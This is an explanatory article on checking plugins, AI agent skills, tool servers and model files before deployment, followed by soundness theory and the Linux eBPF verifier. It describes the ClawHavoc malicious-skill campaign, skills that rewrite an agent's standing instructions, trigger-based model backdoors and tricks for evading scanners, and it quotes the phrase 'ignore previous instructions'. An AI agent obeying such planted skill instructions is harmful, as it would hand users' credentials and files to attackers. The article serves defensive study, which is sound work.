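# Verifying third-party plugins and model components before deployment

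## What is being checked, and when

Organisations seldom write all the software they run. They install third-party plugins, code packages, trained models and instructions for AI agents. These components work inside the organisation's own systems, often with access to its files and passwords. Verification before deployment means examining such a component and deciding whether it may run.

The ClawHavoc campaign of early 2026 illustrates the difficulty. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that runs on users' own computers, where it can execute commands, change files and send data over the network. Users extend it with *agent skills*, bundles of natural-language instructions, often with scripts, that the agent loads to perform a task. Most users find these skills on ClawHub, a public marketplace. The security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub at the time, found 341 malicious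 ones, and attributed 335 of those to what appeared to be a single operation.

The malicious skills looked like useful tools, such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers or YouTube video summarisers, and had professional-looking documentation. The "Prerequisites" section listed a helper program to install first, which was actually malware. Windows users got a link to a password-protected archive, along with the password, which was there only to stop antivirus software from scanning the contents. Mac users got a command to paste into the terminal that installed Atomic Stealer, which collects stored passwords, browser data, remote-login keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

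Koi's count rose to 824 by 16 February, when the marketplace held over 10,700 skills. *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the Chinese security response team Antiy CERT, gives 1,184 malicious packages by 5 February. That figure is higher because it covers everything that had ever appeared on ClawHub, including packages the operators had since removed. Two accounts had uploaded 1,067 of the 1,184. Publishing required only an instruction file and a GitHub account at least a week old. Nobody could have told the attackers' twelve accounts from those of honest newcomers, because no marketplace tied publications to verified identities (*Towards Secure Agent Skills*, 2026).

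VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes one of these skills, "Yahoo Finance". VirusTotal submits files to many antivirus engines at once, and none of them flagged the skill. Its archive contained almost no code, and the danger came from a paragraph of English and a program stored elsewhere.

### Kinds of component

What a component contains largely determines what a check can find out about it.

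*Machine code* is instructions that a processor executes directly, as in a compiled audio plugin. *Bytecode* is similar instructions for a virtual machine, a program that executes them, as with Java or WebAssembly. Every instruction in both has a specified effect, so a checker can reason about what the whole program will do. *Source packages*, from registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, contain program text that a person can try to read. A malicious package usually acts as soon as someone installs or imports it, according to *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing detection tools. An inspector can therefore start with the code that runs at those times.

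Skills rely on *natural-language instructions*. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and made it an open standard that December. A skill is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md, which has a name, a description and instructions in ordinary prose. Scripts and reference documents are optional. A language model interprets the prose, and no specification defines what a given sentence will make it do, so a different model, or the same model in a different conversation, may act differently. Of the 703 malicious skills from ClawHub that *MalSkillBench* classifies, 607 (86.3%) used a fake prerequisite like those of ClawHavoc. A few rewrote the agent's own standing instructions, and therefore its goals, an attack with no counterpart in ordinary packages.

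*Tool servers* give an agent access to outside systems such as databases or calendars. Most discussion of them concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A developer writes an MCP server, a program that offers tools (such as "search files") and a schema describing each tool's inputs and outputs. The application that contains the agent connects to the server as a client and can then call the tools. The schema does not limit what the server does. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) notes that a server that claims to search files may also execute arbitrary commands, and that the protocol cannot detect or prevent this. Sometimes the server's code cannot be inspected either, because it runs on machines the publisher controls. The security vendor Ox Security studied 542,207 open-source components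 between July and October 2026 and found that 67% of MCP servers ran this way, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*.

Trained models are also checked. *Weights* are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what a neural network computes. A toy spam filter might multiply the number of times "prize" occurs in a message by 2.1 and the number of times "meeting" occurs by −1.3, then block the message if the sum exceeds 1. Those two multipliers are its weights, and a large language model has billions of them. A *model file* stores weights on disk, and some file formats can also carry program code that runs when someone loads the file. The code and the weights are separate dangers, because a file with no hidden code may still hold weights that somebody trained to make the model misbehave.

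An *adapter* is a small set of extra weights that changes the behaviour of an existing model. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), keeps a large weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product $BA$ of two thin matrices, so the model computes with $W + BA$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, they contain 65,536 together. An adapter does nothing by itself, and its effect depends on the model it is added to, which may come from another supplier.

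A *backdoor*, in machine learning, is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger known to whoever planted it. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* gives the example of an authentication model that works normally until a particular input pattern makes it let an intruder in. (Security firms also use the word for any concealed means of remote access, which is a different thing.)

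### From supplier to running system

In January 2026, the rule about week-old accounts was almost the only barrier to uploading a skill like "Yahoo Finance" to ClawHub. According to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*, VirusTotal now scans every published skill, and ClawHub approves the harmless ones, labels the suspicious ones, blocks the malicious ones and repeats the scan daily. A check at the marketplace protects every customer at once, but the marketplace's operators cannot know what a particular customer would want to forbid.

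The customer can check again at installation. *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes such a check at the company Workloft, where a script scans each skill before it enters the skills folder and refuses it on any finding of high or critical severity. At this stage the customer can also apply its own *safety policy*, an exact statement of what the component may never do, such as "never send the contents of the customer database over the network". The last opportunity to check is at loading, when the agent opens SKILL.md or a program reads a model file into memory. A check at this point has the advantage of examining the same bytes that are about to take effect.

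None of these checks would have examined the Atomic Stealer program itself, because it is downloaded only after somebody follows the bundle's instructions. Whoever controls the download address can also change what it delivers at any time. A check of the bundle can only flag the instruction to download.

Models go through more steps before deployment. After downloading a model, an organisation commonly fine-tunes it (continues training it on its own data), tests it, optimises it for its hardware and saves the result. Each of these steps may change the weights, so findings about the downloaded model may not apply to the deployed version.

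All the checks on this route so far can be *static checks*, which examine a component without running it. A simple example is searching a package's source text for unfamiliar internet addresses. Other safeguards require the component to run. *Testing* means running it on selected inputs and checking the results. A *sandbox* is a closed-off environment that limits what a running component can reach. *Runtime monitoring* tracks the component in service and raises an alarm or halts it when something looks wrong. Testing provides evidence about the inputs tried, so a backdoored model passes every test that omits the trigger. Monitoring covers behaviour in actual use, but it has to react before the damage is done.

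Some checks before deployment are dynamic. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology built SkillDetonate, which runs a suspicious skill in a sandbox and checks whether it reads sensitive data and sends it out. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* explains that the tool misses any payload that depends on an instruction the agent skips during that run. Static checks avoid this problem because they don't depend on a run, but they have to infer behaviour from text or numbers.

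### Four questions

It helps to ask separately whether a component's file is intact, who made it, what it can do, and what it is meant to do. It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

In October 2026, someone placed a tampered build of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on Open VSX, a marketplace for editor extensions. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that the attacker had put extra code in front of the normal program. The code ran as soon as the editor loaded the file and opened the machine to remote login. The editor company Cursor said that its marketplace had offered the build for about 11 hours, to at most 5,000 users. Comparing the file with a genuine release should expose a change like this, and a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file) makes the comparison easy. But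 the comparison requires a good copy. Ox Security reports that 82% were malicious in the first version it observed, which can only mean 82% of the components it had flagged, and no good copy existed for that 82%.

Knowing who made a file does not guarantee that it is safe to run. From July 2026 an attacker published "improved" copies of popular coding skills, and ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) summarises how they worked. Each copy contained the real updater for Notepad++, a well-known text editor, renamed but still carrying its valid digital signature. When the updater starts, it loads a library file from its own folder, where the attacker had put a malicious one. The updater was intact and its signature correctly identified its maker, but neither fact protected users from the malicious library.

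A component's capabilities are what it *can* do: which files it can read, which commands it can run, and where it can send data. Outside the main campaign, Koi found a skill called "rankaj" that looked like a weather tool. Its code read the file where OpenClaw keeps its access keys and sent the contents to an outside address. A careful reader or a suitable program can find both actions in the code.

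It is harder to tell from the code alone whether they amount to theft. A legitimate skill for moving a user's settings to a new computer might need the same two abilities. The difference lies in what the supplier told the user and what the user wanted. For this reason, *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), a comparison of scanners for skills, argues that analysis must cover intent, disclosure, authority and the movement of data as well as executable code. A customer can avoid part of the difficulty by restating a skill's purpose as limits on what it can do. A program cannot check the rule "this skill should only report the weather", but it may well be able to check "this skill may not read the key file". The customer has to write these limits, and they never fully capture the purpose.

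### Careless and malicious suppliers

VirusTotal found two groups among the skills it flagged. Many came from careless authors and had ordinary defects: hardcoded passwords, excessive permissions, and commands assembled from unchecked input. Others came from people who meant harm. Bhardwaj cites two surveys that suggest how common each group is. In one, 26.1% of 42,447 skills had at least one vulnerability; in the other, researchers confirmed that 157 of 98,380 skills, or about 0.16%, were malicious. At the time of Koi's audit, 12% of the skills on ClawHub were malicious. The surveys covered different registries and used different criteria, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but malicious skills seem to be rare on average and to appear in bursts.

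A careless supplier makes the same mistakes whether or not anyone is looking for them, so a tool that finds 90% of them in a fair sample will probably find about 90% in the next batch. A malicious supplier can download the same tool and keep revising a component until it passes. The password on the ClawHavoc archives was this kind of adaptation, as was the malicious line that Koi found around line 180 of two otherwise working trading skills. That line ran during an ordinary search, and Koi's explanation for its placement is that reviewers tend to concentrate on installation steps and obvious entry points. In November, the makers of the fake coding skills padded their library files to between 8 and 16 megabytes, which dilutes the randomness that scanners use to detect encrypted content. A detection rate measured on last month's attacks is therefore weak evidence about next month's, at least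 where attackers can get the tool.

### Scanners and verifiers

A *scanner* looks for signs of harm and gives a verdict, but it does not prove that there is no harm. It might search for known malicious addresses or use a language model to assess SKILL.md. Bhardwaj quotes the documentation of Cisco's skill scanner: "no findings does not mean no risk".

Scanners can flag harmless components as harmful (*false positives*) and pass harmful ones as harmless (*false negatives*). Alfred and Bob ran NVIDIA's scanner SkillSpector over 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files at Workloft and got 276 findings of high or critical severity. They read all of them. None revealed a malicious component, seven pointed to real weaknesses, and the other 269 were false alarms. Some false alarms came from skills that quote "ignore previous instructions" to warn the agent against it. An example of a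 false negative is one of the fake coding skills, which had passed three independent security audits on the marketplace skills.sh and was still there on 26 November 2026.

Because malicious components are rare, even a modest false positive rate creates a lot of work. In the survey that found 157 malicious skills among 98,380, a scanner that wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones would raise about 1,960 false alarms and at most 157 correct ones. With at least twelve false alarms for every correct one, reviewers may start to check them less carefully.

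A *verifier* accepts a component only if it can prove that the component satisfies the safety policy. Given the policy "this plugin never writes outside its own memory", for example, it rejects any plugin for which it cannot find a proof, including harmless ones. Bhardwaj's tool, SkillFortify, is meant to provide this kind of guarantee by certifying that a skill cannot reach resources beyond those it declares, within the limits of Bhardwaj's model of what skills do. How useful such a certificate is depends on whether the verifier is sound, meaning that everything it accepts satisfies the policy, and on whether a program can check the policy at all.

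## Which properties a check can certify

Let $S$ be the set of all possible plugins that satisfy a safety policy, and let $A$ be the set that a checker accepts. The checker is *sound* if $A \subseteq S$, meaning everything it accepts is safe, and *complete* if $S \subseteq A$, meaning it accepts everything that is safe. If a rejection counts as a positive, a sound checker has no false negatives and a complete one has no false positives.

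Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a program can be sound by rejecting every plugin or complete by accepting every plugin. The customer would like a program that always reaches an answer and is both sound and complete, so that $A = S$.

Both terms are also relative to the policy. A checker can be sound for the policy "never writes outside its own memory" and still accept a plugin that emails the customer database to a stranger, because that policy does not cover email.

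### Why no checker is perfect

Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), use the policy that a program may never write to the boot sector, the part of a disk holding the first code that runs when a computer starts. Suppose somebody had a perfect checker for this policy. An argument that Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (2017), makes about viruses would turn the checker into a solution to the *halting problem*, which is to tell, for any program, whether it will eventually stop. It goes as follows:

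1. Take any program $P$.
2. Change $P$ so that everything it writes goes to a temporary copy of the disk. This does not affect whether $P$ stops, but $P$ can no longer touch the real boot sector.
3. Build a plugin that runs the changed $P$ and then writes one byte to the real boot sector.
4. Give the plugin to the checker.

If $P$ stops, the plugin then makes the forbidden write and violates the policy. If $P$ runs forever, the plugin never reaches that write and satisfies the policy. So the checker rejects the plugin exactly when $P$ stops. The argument needs step 2 because otherwise $P$ might write to the boot sector itself and then run forever.

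Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program solves the halting problem, so the perfect checker cannot exist. Running $P$ does not help, because if it has not stopped after a million steps, it may still stop on the next one.

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, gives a shorter argument that resembles Turing's. A plugin could contain a copy of the checker and run it on the plugin's own code. It could then write to the boot sector if the checker accepts it and do nothing if the checker rejects it, so the checker would be wrong in both cases.

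The same limit applies beyond boot sectors. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, covers almost every question about what programs compute. Call two programs equivalent if they stop on the same inputs and give the same results. A set of programs respects equivalence if, whenever it contains a program, it also contains every equivalent program. It is nontrivial if it contains some programs but not all. The course notes *Rice's Theorem* state that no program can decide membership in any nontrivial set that respects equivalence. If forbidden actions count as part of a plugin's results, most safety policies describe sets of this kind.

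Rice's theorem does not cover every property of a program. Whether the source text contains a particular internet address is a property of the text, so a checker can search for it. Whether a program stops within 100 steps is also decidable, as Hamlen and colleagues point out. A program can read at most 100 input symbols in 100 steps, so a checker can try every possible input of that length. The theorem does not apply to this property because equivalent programs can take different numbers of steps.

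Real computers have finite memory, unlike the idealised machines in these proofs. A checker could therefore, in principle, run a program until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state, which would mean it would loop forever. Evans mentions this possibility and adds that the number of steps is astronomically large. One kilobyte of memory has $2^{8192}$ possible states, a number with 2,467 digits.

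### Giving up completeness

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program, but it allows a sound checker that rejects some safe programs.

Suppose a verifier accepts a plugin only if every disk write either has a fixed address outside the boot sector or comes after an address check that the plugin cannot skip. Every plugin it accepts satisfies the policy. It also rejects the plugin built from $P$, without examining $P$. If $P$ runs forever, the plugin never reaches its boot-sector write and the rejection is a false positive, but few honest suppliers need to include a write that never runs.

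Hamlen and colleagues call such a stricter, decidable rule a *conservative approximation* of the original policy. Designing a verifier well depends largely on choosing an approximation that ordinary plugins can meet. If a harmless plugin fails, its supplier can often fix it, for example by adding the missing test.

Even if a malicious supplier keeps revising a component until a sound verifier accepts it, the accepted version satisfies the policy.

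### What one run can refute

How well a check works depends on the kind of policy. An *execution* is the sequence of states that a program passes through in one run. A property is a set of executions, and a program has the property if all its possible executions belong to the set.

A *safety property* requires that some bad thing never happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, define it by what a violation looks like. If an execution $\sigma$ is not in the property $P$, then there is a point $i$ by which the damage is done, and no continuation $\beta$ of the first $i$ states, $\sigma_i$, can repair it:

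$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

"Never opens a network connection" is a safety property, because a single run that opens a connection violates it, and nothing the plugin does later can undo the violation. Whether an action violates a safety property can also depend on what the plugin did earlier. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example "no message after reading a file", under which a plugin may send messages only until it first reads a file. The fake weather skill "rankaj", which read OpenClaw's access keys and sent them to an outside address, would have violated this policy.

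*Memory safety* is also in this class. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, consider a plugin that runs inside the core of an operating system, where a table holds entries for many users. The plugin may read its own user's entry, may change one word of it if a marker in the entry allows this, and may not touch any other entry. They state this rule exactly by describing an imaginary processor that works like the real one but checks every address before reading or writing there, and gets stuck if the address is off limits. A plugin is memory-safe if this processor never gets stuck while running it.

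To prove a safety property, a verifier looks for an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start, stays true after every instruction, and rules out the forbidden behavior. For the policy about messages, an invariant might be "either the plugin has read no file, or it has reached a part of its code that contains no send instruction". Interval analysis, which tracks the range of values each variable can take, finds many useful invariants automatically.

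Testing every input for ever longer runs will eventually reveal any violation of a safety property, but it can never confirm that a plugin is safe, so a verifier needs a proof. Runtime monitors can enforce policies that no static check decides exactly, because instead of predicting whether a plugin will ever take a forbidden step, a monitor only has to stop the plugin when it is about to take one.

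Schneider shows that a monitor limited to watching a program's steps and halting it can enforce only safety properties. For the other policies below, a customer must either analyse the plugin in advance or accept a stricter safety property that implies the desired policy.

### What no finite run can refute

A plugin that does nothing satisfies every policy of the form "never does X". To require that it gets something done, a customer needs a *liveness property*, which says that some good thing eventually happens. In Alpern and Schneider's definition, every unfinished execution $\alpha$ still has some continuation $\beta$ that satisfies the property:

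$$\forall \alpha\; \exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P$$

Termination, the property that a program eventually stops, is the standard example of a property that no amount of waiting can refute, because the program might stop at the next step. Testing cannot establish it either if there are infinitely many possible inputs.

The proof technique is different too. The verifier has to find a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever, such as the number of files still to process. Such a quantity is obvious in a loop over a list, but a loop that waits for a server's reply may not have one unless the verifier assumes that the server answers.

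Customers can often avoid the problem by setting a deadline. "The plugin stops within ten seconds" is a safety property, because a run that is still going after ten seconds refutes it. A monitor can enforce it by killing the plugin at the deadline. But if the plugin must *answer* within ten seconds, killing it does not produce an answer. Schneider makes a similar point about policies that limit how long a user may wait for a resource. A monitor cannot enforce them by stopping the program, because time keeps passing.

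Alpern and Schneider prove that every property of individual executions is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Secrecy is not a property of individual executions, so safety and liveness together do not cover everything a customer could want.

### What takes two runs to refute

A plugin that can read the user's password might send only one word, "yes" or "no", to its maker's server. An inspector who sees it send "yes" in one run can't tell from that run whether it leaked anything. The plugin might always send "yes", or it might do so only when the password begins with a letter from the first half of the alphabet. A filter that searches outgoing messages for the password would find nothing in either case. To tell the difference, the inspector has to compare two runs that start identically except for the password. If the messages differ, the plugin has leaked information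 about the password, and with enough such answers the server could recover all of it.

*Noninterference* is the requirement that secrets make no difference to what an outsider can observe. The original definition, by Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, concerned users with high and low security clearances: removing the high users' commands must not change what the low users see. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, also discuss a version better suited to the password example, called observational determinism. If $T$ is the set of all executions of a plugin, then

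$$\forall t, t' \in T:\quad t_0 =_L t'_0 \;\Rightarrow\; t \approx_L t'$$

Here $t_0 =_L t'_0$ means that the two executions start in states that look the same to an outsider who cannot see the secrets, and $t \approx_L t'$ means that the executions as a whole look the same to that outsider.

Requirements like this are *hyperproperties*. An ordinary property is a set of allowed executions, and a program satisfies it if each of its executions is in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of allowed sets of executions, so whether a program satisfies it can depend on how the program's executions relate to one another. A limit on mean response time over all runs is another example, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

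Observational determinism is not a safety property, but two finite runs are enough to refute it, so a verifier can check it using a method called *self-composition*. The verifier copies the plugin's program, renames every variable in the copy, and joins the two into one program. It then tries to prove that if the public variables of both halves match at the start, they match at the end, whatever the secrets were. This is an ordinary safety property of the combined program, so the verifier can use invariants again. Clarkson and Schneider extend the method to any policy that a fixed number $k$ of finite runs can refute, by combining $k$ copies.

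The guarantee covers only what the definition treats as observable. The version of observational determinism that Clarkson and Schneider discuss allows a program to leak information through whether it stops, so a plugin that loops forever when the password begins with "a" could pass the check. If the model of executions omits timing, a plugin could also leak information by answering more slowly for some passwords.

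Under some weaker definitions of secrecy, removing some of a system's possible executions can also turn a secure system into an insecure one. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. It satisfies the policy "the possible outputs do not depend on the secret" because it can output 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. If a programmer makes the system always output the secret bit, every run of the new system was a possible run of the old one, but the new system leaks the secret. Removing possible executions never breaks an ordinary property or observational determinism. A customer who will configure or modify a component after checking it therefore has a reason to prefer observational determinism, the stricter definition.

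Noninterference is also too strict for many useful plugins. A weather plugin has to send the user's location to a server, so the location affects what an outsider sees. The customer then has to state which information may leave and where it may go.

Alternatively, the customer can keep the secret out of the program's reach. Hamlen and colleagues discuss a file whose existence must stay secret from untrusted programs. No monitor can enforce exactly this policy, but a tool can rewrite each program so that its directory listings omit the file, without working out whether the original program would have leaked anything.

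### Properties that somebody has to describe

*Functional correctness* means that a plugin does what it should. In Alpern and Schneider's theory, *partial correctness*, the requirement that a program never stops with a wrong result, is a safety property, and adding termination gives *total correctness*. Logically, then, functional correctness need not be harder to certify than secrecy, but it is harder in practice because somebody must define a wrong result separately for each kind of plugin.

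Even simple properties are easy to define incorrectly. The specification for a plugin that sorts a list has to say that the output is in order and that it contains the same items as the input. Without the second requirement, a plugin that always returns an empty list would satisfy the specification. For a plugin that summarises videos, nobody knows how to write an exact definition of a good summary. The lack of exact definitions also limits what anyone can prove about the learned behaviour of neural networks.

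The property "is not malicious" has no formal statement. Cohen defined a virus exactly, as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an evolved one. He pointed out that a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code) meets this definition when it compiles a new version of itself. He also wrote that the services viruses use are "legitimate in legitimate uses". Evans gives the example of a program that replaces advertisements in web pages, which could be malware, an advertisement blocker the user chose, or something the user knowingly accepted in exchange for something else. *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* argues that even a virus that only plays a tune does harm, because users do not want it and must spend time and money removing it. In each case, whether the program is harmful depends partly on what people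 want, which is not in the code.

### The backup plugin and the thief

Suppose a plugin copies every file in the user's documents folder to a server once a day. Anna installs it because she wants backups, and she knows the server belongs to a company she pays. Ben installs it because a web page told him it would speed up his computer. Both run exactly the same code, which sends files to the same address, but it amounts to data theft only for Ben, who didn't agree to the copying.

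No policy discussed so far distinguishes the two copies. If one is memory-safe, so is the other. Both violate "never opens a network connection", so that policy protects Ben but denies Anna her backups. Either both finish their daily run or neither does. Noninterference rejects both, since what they send depends on the contents of private files. If the specification is "after each run, the server holds a copy of every document", both are functionally correct, including the one that steals documents.

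Schneider defines a security policy as a condition on the set of a program's possible executions. Two plugins with the same code, running on the same kind of machine, have the same set of possible executions, so they satisfy the same policies. Even a checker that could solve the halting problem could not tell them apart, so this limit does not come from Rice's theorem.

A check can tell them apart only if it receives information beyond the code. One way is to give each user their own policy: "documents may go only to addresses on this user's list". Anna's list contains the backup company's address and Ben's list is empty, so a verifier can accept the plugin for Anna and reject it for Ben. This policy is a safety property, and it is fairly easy to check if the plugin's destination is fixed.

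Another way is to make consent part of the execution. The operating system could ask the user to approve each destination, and the policy could forbid sending a document to any destination the user has not yet approved. The silent plugin would then fail for both users, and its supplier would have to add the request. This works only if the user understands the request. Ben might approve it because he still thinks he is speeding up his computer.

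Neither policy covers what happens to the files afterwards. If Anna's backup company later sells her documents, the sale happens on the company's own server and is not part of any execution of the plugin.

### Writing the policy

A check certifies that a component conforms to a policy. In Necula and Lee's scheme, whoever will run the code writes that policy and publishes it for suppliers to meet. The protection is weaker if suppliers write the policy themselves. The maker of Ben's plugin could truthfully declare, in a file that Ben never opens, that the plugin reads all documents and sends them to its server, and the plugin would pass a check against that declaration.

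Even when customers write the exact policy themselves, it may not match what they intended. Schneider's rule about messages and files refers to two kinds of event, sending and reading. He warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some deep inside it, and that the definition of "send" has to include them all. He recommends building a policy from several small rules, all of which must hold, because one large rule is hard to understand. Customers can also try a rule on sample executions before relying on it, to see whether it stops what they meant to stop.

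An omission in a policy can be easy to miss. Suppose a customer forbids network connections but lets a plugin write to a folder that another program automatically copies to the internet. The plugin can send out documents by saving them in that folder. A sound verifier will correctly accept the plugin, because the plugin itself never opens a connection.

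## Verifiers that analyse a plugin before loading it

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, contains one of the most heavily used verifiers. A plugin inside the kernel shares memory with everything the kernel manages, so a faulty one can crash the machine and a malicious one can take it over. Linux has nevertheless let users load small plugins, called eBPF programs, into a running kernel since 2014. Companies use them to route network traffic, measure performance and enforce security rules.

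Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues (2024), in *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel*, describe how an eBPF program is loaded into the kernel. The supplier compiles the program from a language such as C into eBPF bytecode. A loader passes the bytecode to the kernel, where the verifier examines it. If the verifier accepts it, the kernel translates it into machine code and attaches it to a *hook*, a point in the kernel's own code such as the arrival of a network packet. The program then runs whenever execution reaches that point. Lim, Prasad and colleagues (2024) point out in *SafeBPF* that nothing checks the program's memory accesses while it runs, so the kernel relies on the verifier's decision being correct.

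The verifier applies much the same policy to every program, so nobody has to write a specification for each plugin. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) summarises the policy. A program may access only the memory it has been given, and must use each piece of data according to its type. It must also release any lock it takes, stay within a small stack (its working memory), avoid errors such as division by zero, and eventually stop.

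### Running a program on sets of values

*Abstract interpretation* runs a program with a set of possible values for each variable instead of a single value, so it covers all executions at once. Arbitrary sets would take too much space, so the analysis uses sets with short descriptions, such as intervals. If a variable can be 2, 4 or 5, the smallest interval that includes these values is [2, 5], which also contains 3. The analysis is still sound with extra values, as long as each set includes every value the variable can actually take.

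Each instruction needs a counterpart that works on descriptions. Let $\gamma(a)$ be the set that a description $a$ stands for, let $f$ be a real operation such as adding 10, and let $g$ be its counterpart. Vishwanathan, Shachnai and colleagues (2021), in *Sound, Precise, and Fast Abstract Interpretation with Tristate Numbers*, define $g$ as sound if, for every description $a$,

$$f(\gamma(a)) \subseteq \gamma(g(a))$$

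The real result always lies in the set that $g$ produces. For example, adding 10 to [2, 6] gives [12, 16]. If every counterpart is sound and no value in any of the sets breaks the policy, no real run can break it. The verifier has to reject the program if any value breaks the policy, even if no real run would produce that value.

Intervals cannot express that a number is a multiple of four, which matters because some memory accesses must start at such an address. For each register (one of eleven slots that each hold a 64-bit number), the verifier therefore also records whether each bit is 0, 1 or unknown. If x marks an unknown bit, the pattern 01x0 stands for the binary numbers 0100 and 0110, which are 4 and 6. Linux programmers call such a pattern a *tristate number*. If a register has the interval [2, 6] and the pattern 01x0, the verifier can shrink the interval to [4, 6].

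The Linux eBPF verifier keeps one tristate number and four intervals for each register, according to *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026). It needs four intervals because the same bits represent different numbers depending on whether a program treats them as signed or unsigned, and whether it uses all 64 bits or only the lower 32.

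Arithmetic can quickly reduce the number of bits whose values the verifier can determine. In an example from the kernel's documentation, *eBPF verifier*, a program reads one byte into a register, so the upper 56 bits are 0 and the lower eight are unknown. The program sets one of those eight to 1 and then adds 1 to the register. A carry could run through all eight low bits into the ninth, so nine bits are then unknown, including the one the program had set.

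The verifier also tracks which registers hold pointers (memory addresses). If a program adds two pointers, the verifier treats the result as a plain number and rejects any attempt to use it as an address. A table lookup returns "a pointer or null" because the entry may not exist, so the program must compare the result with null before using it.

Comparisons also narrow the sets of possible values. After a program tests whether a number is greater than 8, the number's minimum is 9 on one branch and its maximum is 8 on the other. The documentation gives the example of a program that reads bytes 12 and 13 of a network packet. The program first compares the packet's start plus 14 with the packet's end, and exits if the packet is too short. On the remaining path, the verifier marks the first 14 bytes as safe to access, which include the two being read. Without the comparison, the verifier would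 reject the read, even if every packet on that network were long enough.

The verifier follows each path through the program separately, and a program with 20 independent branches in a row has about a million paths. To save work, the verifier abandons a path when it reaches an instruction it has already checked with sets of possible values at least as wide as the current ones. It can do this safely because any code that is safe for the wider sets is also safe for the narrower ones.

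This is still not enough for every program, so the verifier also limits program size. Lim and colleagues give the limits as 4,096 instructions for users without administrator rights and a million for those with them. The verifier also has to make sure that the program stops, and a finite check can determine whether it does so within a set bound. The verifier once rejected all loops, and the documentation still says it does, but Lim and colleagues say that it now rejects only unbounded ones.

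### A safe program that the verifier rejects

Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give an example of a harmless program that fails. It records two stack traces, which are lists of the functions running at a given moment, one after the other in a buffer of 800 bytes. The steps are:

1. Write the first trace at the start of the buffer, using at most 800 bytes. The call returns the number of bytes written, $u$, or a negative number if it failed.
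2. If $u$ is negative, stop.
3. Write the second trace at offset $u$, using at most $800 - u$ bytes.

The second write can never pass the end of the buffer, because $u + (800 - u) = 800$. If the first trace took 300 bytes, for example, the second starts at byte 300 and has 500 bytes available.

The verifier computes the offset and the size separately. After step 2, $u$ lies in [0, 800], so the offset does too. The size is [800, 800] − [0, 800], which is again [0, 800]. The sum gives the range in which the second write could end:

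$$[0, 800] + [0, 800] = [0, 1600]$$

The verifier rejects the program because 1,600 is beyond the end of the buffer. But the second write could end at byte 1,600 only if $u$ were 800 in the offset and 0 in the size. Each interval is correct by itself, but the intervals don't record how the offset and size are related. Tristate numbers don't help, because they too describe one register at a time.

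Some forms of abstract interpretation do keep such relations. *Octagons* record limits on the sum or difference of two variables, so they can express "offset plus size is at most 800". But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of variables, and the analysis has to keep the limits up to date. Cai and colleagues consider these methods impractical inside the kernel because they take too long and would add a lot of code to it.

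The supplier can get the program accepted by giving up some flexibility. If each trace gets its own half of the buffer, the second write starts at exactly 400 and uses at most 400 bytes, so it ends somewhere in [400, 800]. Then a first trace of 500 bytes no longer fits, even when the second half is nearly empty. (A supplier who wants to keep the original program can instead supply a proof of the missing relation, provided the kernel has a checker for such proofs.)

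Programmers regularly make compromises like this. Jia and colleagues collected 72 changes to eBPF projects that programmers had made only because the verifier rejected a safe program. In 27 of them, the program had exceeded the verifier's limits, so the programmers split it up or simplified it. One network cache designed as two programs ended up as seven. In another 22, they reworded correct C code so that the compiler would produce different bytecode, since the verifier examines only the bytecode.

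The share of rejections that are mistaken is harder to estimate. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, reproduced 235 rejections from forum questions, bug reports, past fixes and the kernel's own tests. The source code was correct in 44 of them (19%). The fix was in the compiler for 18 of these, in the programmer's set-up for 14 and in the verifier for 12. People are more likely to report a rejection that puzzles them, so the true share may be lower.

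### When the verifier is wrong

Accepting an unsafe plugin can let an attacker take over the customer's machine, which is more serious than the delay to the supplier when a safe plugin is rejected. A single unsound operation in the verifier is enough to make every later check unreliable. Suppose a bug makes the verifier record a register as exactly 0 when it is really 1. An attacker can multiply that register by 10,000 and use the result as an offset into a buffer. The verifier computes $0 \times 10{,}000 = 0$ and accepts the access, but the program reads or writes memory 10,000 bytes further on.

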